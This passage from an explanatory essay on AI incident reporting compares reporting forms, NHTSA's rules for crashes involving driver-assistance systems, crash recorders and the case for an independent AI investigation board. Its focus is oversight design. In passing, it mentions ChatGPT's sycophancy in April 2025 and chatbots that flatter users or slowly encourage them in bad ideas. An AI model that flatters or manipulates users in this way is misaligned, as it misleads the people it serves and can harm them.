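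| OECD | Was the AI a direct cause or a contributing factor? | No |
| OECD | What failed in the data, model or system? | Yes |
| CSET | What technical documents describe the system? | No |
| Sidhu and colleagues | What did the system do or fail to do? | No |
| Sidhu and colleagues | When did it return to normal functioning? | Yes |

Forms also differ in whose harm they count. The Commission asks for the number of users affected. That number leaves out the student at Kenwood, who was not a user of the gun detector, and the people who died in the BlueCruise crashes, who were not users of the Fords. Sidhu and colleagues ask separately about users and non-users, and let reporters mark each number as known, estimated or unknown.

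### What missing data costs

NHTSA already has a reporting rule that does not depend on fault. Under a 2021 order, carmakers must report a serious crash if partial automation was in use within 30 seconds of it. A crash counts as serious if, for example, somebody died or went to hospital, an airbag deployed or a vehicle needed towing. Both BlueCruise crashes had to be reported, whether or not anything in the Fords had malfunctioned.

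But a company can report only what it knows. Ford learned of both crashes weeks late because the data its cars sent back did not include whether an airbag had deployed. The Philadelphia car automatically called emergency services, but that feature was not designed to send Ford data on whether BlueCruise was on.

The totals in NHTSA's database therefore depend heavily on how closely each carmaker monitors its cars. The NTSB found that Tesla had filed 2,439 reports by the end of 2025, about 85% of the total, while nine other carmakers had each filed fewer than ten. Tesla has a large fleet with such systems, but more than half of new cars from the other big manufacturers could also steer and control their speed. About 74% of all reports came from cars' data links, and Tesla accounted for 95% of those. These figures imply a total of about 2,870 reports, 430 of them from other companies. Of those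 430, the number that came from data links was about

2,870 × 0.74 × 0.05 ≈ 106,

or roughly a quarter. For Tesla the share was 83%. The NTSB concluded that the database probably does not show the full extent of these crashes or what contributes to them.

Incomplete reporting also makes a careful company look dangerous. Suppose two carmakers each have 100 reportable crashes, and one learns of 90 and the other of 10. The first will appear to have nine times as many crashes, and the second will have little reason to improve its monitoring.

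Even when a crash is reported, there may be no record of what the car's automation was doing, because no U.S. federal rule requires one. The NTSB asked for such a rule in 2017. In 2024 NHTSA extended the period that crash recorders must cover from 5 seconds to 20, but it did not require them to record automation data. It planned to consider that requirement, then dropped the plan in 2025. The European Union has required new models since July 2022 to record the state of their safety systems for the 30 seconds before a crash.

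The BlueCruise module did record the Philadelphia crash, but it saved only the last two seconds, which limited what investigators could learn about how the car ahead had moved out of the way. Recorded data matters most when nothing has broken, because a setting, an alert or a confidence score doesn't remain after a crash the way a snapped bolt does, unless the software saves it.

Sidhu and colleagues recommend that AI companies keep the equivalent records, including inputs, outputs, model versions, settings and changes to safeguards or tools. For chatbots, this means storing intimate conversations, and removing names may not be enough to protect people. Automatic monitoring will also miss some incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not monitoring software, reported 38.3% of incidents. Harm without malfunction may be especially hard to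 detect with software that looks for errors and unusual behaviour.

### Who could investigate

In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim reviewed reporting in nine American industries, including nuclear power, aviation and health care. They found that a system can aim to help people learn from harm or to hold someone accountable, but few systems do both. If voluntary reports go to an agency that can issue fines, the people who know most may stay silent. Wei and Heim suggest that AI may need a separate system for each goal.

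They also recommend collecting reports from many kinds of people. American aviation has at least eight voluntary reporting programmes for staff such as pilots, technicians and air traffic controllers. One study estimated that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reached the regulator's reporting systems. Most reports came through one channel, but at least ten others contributed. The vendor, the reviewers, the principal and the police each knew part of what happened at Kenwood, so a report from any one of them would have been incomplete.

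Under Article 73, the company itself investigates first. It must assess the risk, correct the problem, and tell the authorities before making changes that could affect a later analysis of the causes. The Commission's draft counts software updates and overwriting training data as such changes. If this rule had applied to ChatGPT in April 2025, OpenAI would have had to notify an authority before it changed the system prompt to reduce sycophancy. That seems a small burden if a company can send a short notice and act at once. National authorities then have seven days to take appropriate measures, which may be enough time to withdraw a dangerous product but not to find out why it was dangerous.

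Sidhu and colleagues reviewed the published safety policies of 11 AI developers and found that about half described a dedicated process for responding to and investigating incidents. A company could also let outside evaluators investigate. They might see far more than a regulator learns from a form, and they would have less reason than the company's staff to protect its reputation.

But invited evaluators depend on the company's consent, and the company could insist on removing or delaying parts of what they publish. They would also see mainly the developer's side of an incident. An evaluator inside a chatbot company might learn why a model flatters people, but would have no right to see a hospital's records or a school district's messages.

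A legislature could grant such rights to an independent board. Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, has argued since 2017 for a National Algorithms Safety Board, partly inspired by the NTSB. The United States has tried something similar for computer security with the Cyber Safety Review Board, which began work in 2022 and brought together officials and experts from private companies. In a 2024 report, the board concluded that Microsoft could have prevented an intrusion into its email service and that the company's security culture was inadequate.

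That board was useful, but its design had weaknesses that an AI board should avoid. It could not compel anyone to give evidence, so it depended on Microsoft's cooperation. Some of its members worked for technology companies, which gave them expertise but also possible conflicts of interest. In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed all its members while they were examining Chinese intrusions into American phone companies. An AI board would need full-time investigators, members whom a minister could not easily remove, and the power to demand records. It should also be separate from the regulator, so that it could criticise the regulator's rules as the NTSB criticised NHTSA's.

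Such a board need not be expensive by the standards of the industry. The NTSB costs roughly $140 million a year and covers every kind of transport. Suppose that an AI board carried out 20 investigations a year, each requiring five people for a year at $250,000 per person. The direct cost would be

20 × 5 × $250,000 = $25 million.

Hiring investigators may be harder than finding the money, because the people best able to investigate a language model can earn far more by building one.

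### A short report, then a few full investigations

A two-stage design would combine the broad coverage of a database with the depth of an NTSB investigation. In the first stage, a company or anyone else with direct knowledge would send a short report within days. It would cover what the system did, who was harmed and how, which version was running, who was supposed to supervise it, and what records exist. The reporter would not be asked what went wrong. A follow-up could cover which requirement or error rate applied and whether the system had met it.

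In the second stage, a board would choose a few cases to investigate fully, based on severity and recurrence. Recurrence matters because some harms look minor one at a time. If 30 school districts reported that police had confronted a student after reviewers cancelled a gun alert, the pattern would justify a year of work even though no single report would. The board could then study two or three of the cases with CAST.

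The board could also choose serious cases in which nobody had found a malfunction, because looking for a failed part is least useful for explaining them. But if it could investigate only those cases, a developer could avoid an investigation by quickly announcing that it had found a bug, whether or not the bug explained the harm. The board should therefore be free to investigate cases that already have a supposed explanation, as the NTSB did with Waymo's school bus incidents after the company had recalled its software.

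Choosing some cases at random would help for the same reason. It would also provide an estimate of how common harm without malfunction is among reported incidents, which incident databases lack. Suppose a board received 1,000 reports, investigated 40 at random and found no malfunction in 12. The estimate would be 30%, with a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. It would be imprecise and would not cover unreported harms, but it would be better than a count based on news stories. The random investigations could be shorter than the others, though they would still take staff away from more serious cases.

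The Commission's form already distinguishes initial, follow-up and final reports, so the Commission could adopt the reporting part of this design by changing only the questions. The independent investigation would require new legislation.

### The case against the two-stage design

Opponents can point to the work of reviewing reports. If a chatbot has 500 million weekly users, and one in 100,000 of them suffers a reportable harm each week, there would be 5,000 reports a week, or 260,000 a year. At 15 minutes each, reading them would take 65,000 hours a year, or the working time of about 36 people, for a single product. A question about fault would reduce the number of reports, which is one reason regulators like such questions. A high severity threshold would also reduce it, but would exclude Starbucks' baristas and most other people who suffer small, widespread harms. Software could group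 similar reports for staff to review, although it might overlook an unfamiliar kind of harm.

Secrecy is harder to deal with because a report may contain private conversations, trade secrets or a security flaw that attackers could use. Companies may be more candid if an authority keeps reports confidential, since publication gives them a reason to write as little as possible, but outsiders then can't learn from the reports or check that the authority acted. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* (2025), the Commission tells developers of general-purpose models that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. That may reassure a company's lawyers a little, but it does not stop an injured person from using the facts against the company. A board could keep raw evidence confidential and publish its findings, though readers would have to trust its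 account of the evidence.

The most serious objection is that little evidence shows reporting reduces harm. Aviation has extensive reporting and has become much safer, but aircraft, training and air traffic control improved over the same period. Denmark's law on air traffic controllers produced many more reports, but that increase doesn't show that accidents fell. The 91% figure for wildlife collisions shows that reporting can be nearly complete, but not that it prevents collisions.

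Voluntary reporting can miss most harms, even in hospitals. Classen, Resar and colleagues (2011), in *'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events in Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater Than Previously Measured*, examined the records of 795 patients at three American hospitals with voluntary reporting systems. Using several methods, they found 393 cases in which medical care had harmed a patient. Staff had reported four of them. The rest went unreported even though hospital staff are trained professionals who see their patients every day, and many of the harms were physical. A person rejected by a hiring system, or slowly encouraged in a bad idea by a chatbot, is much less likely to know that there is anything to report.
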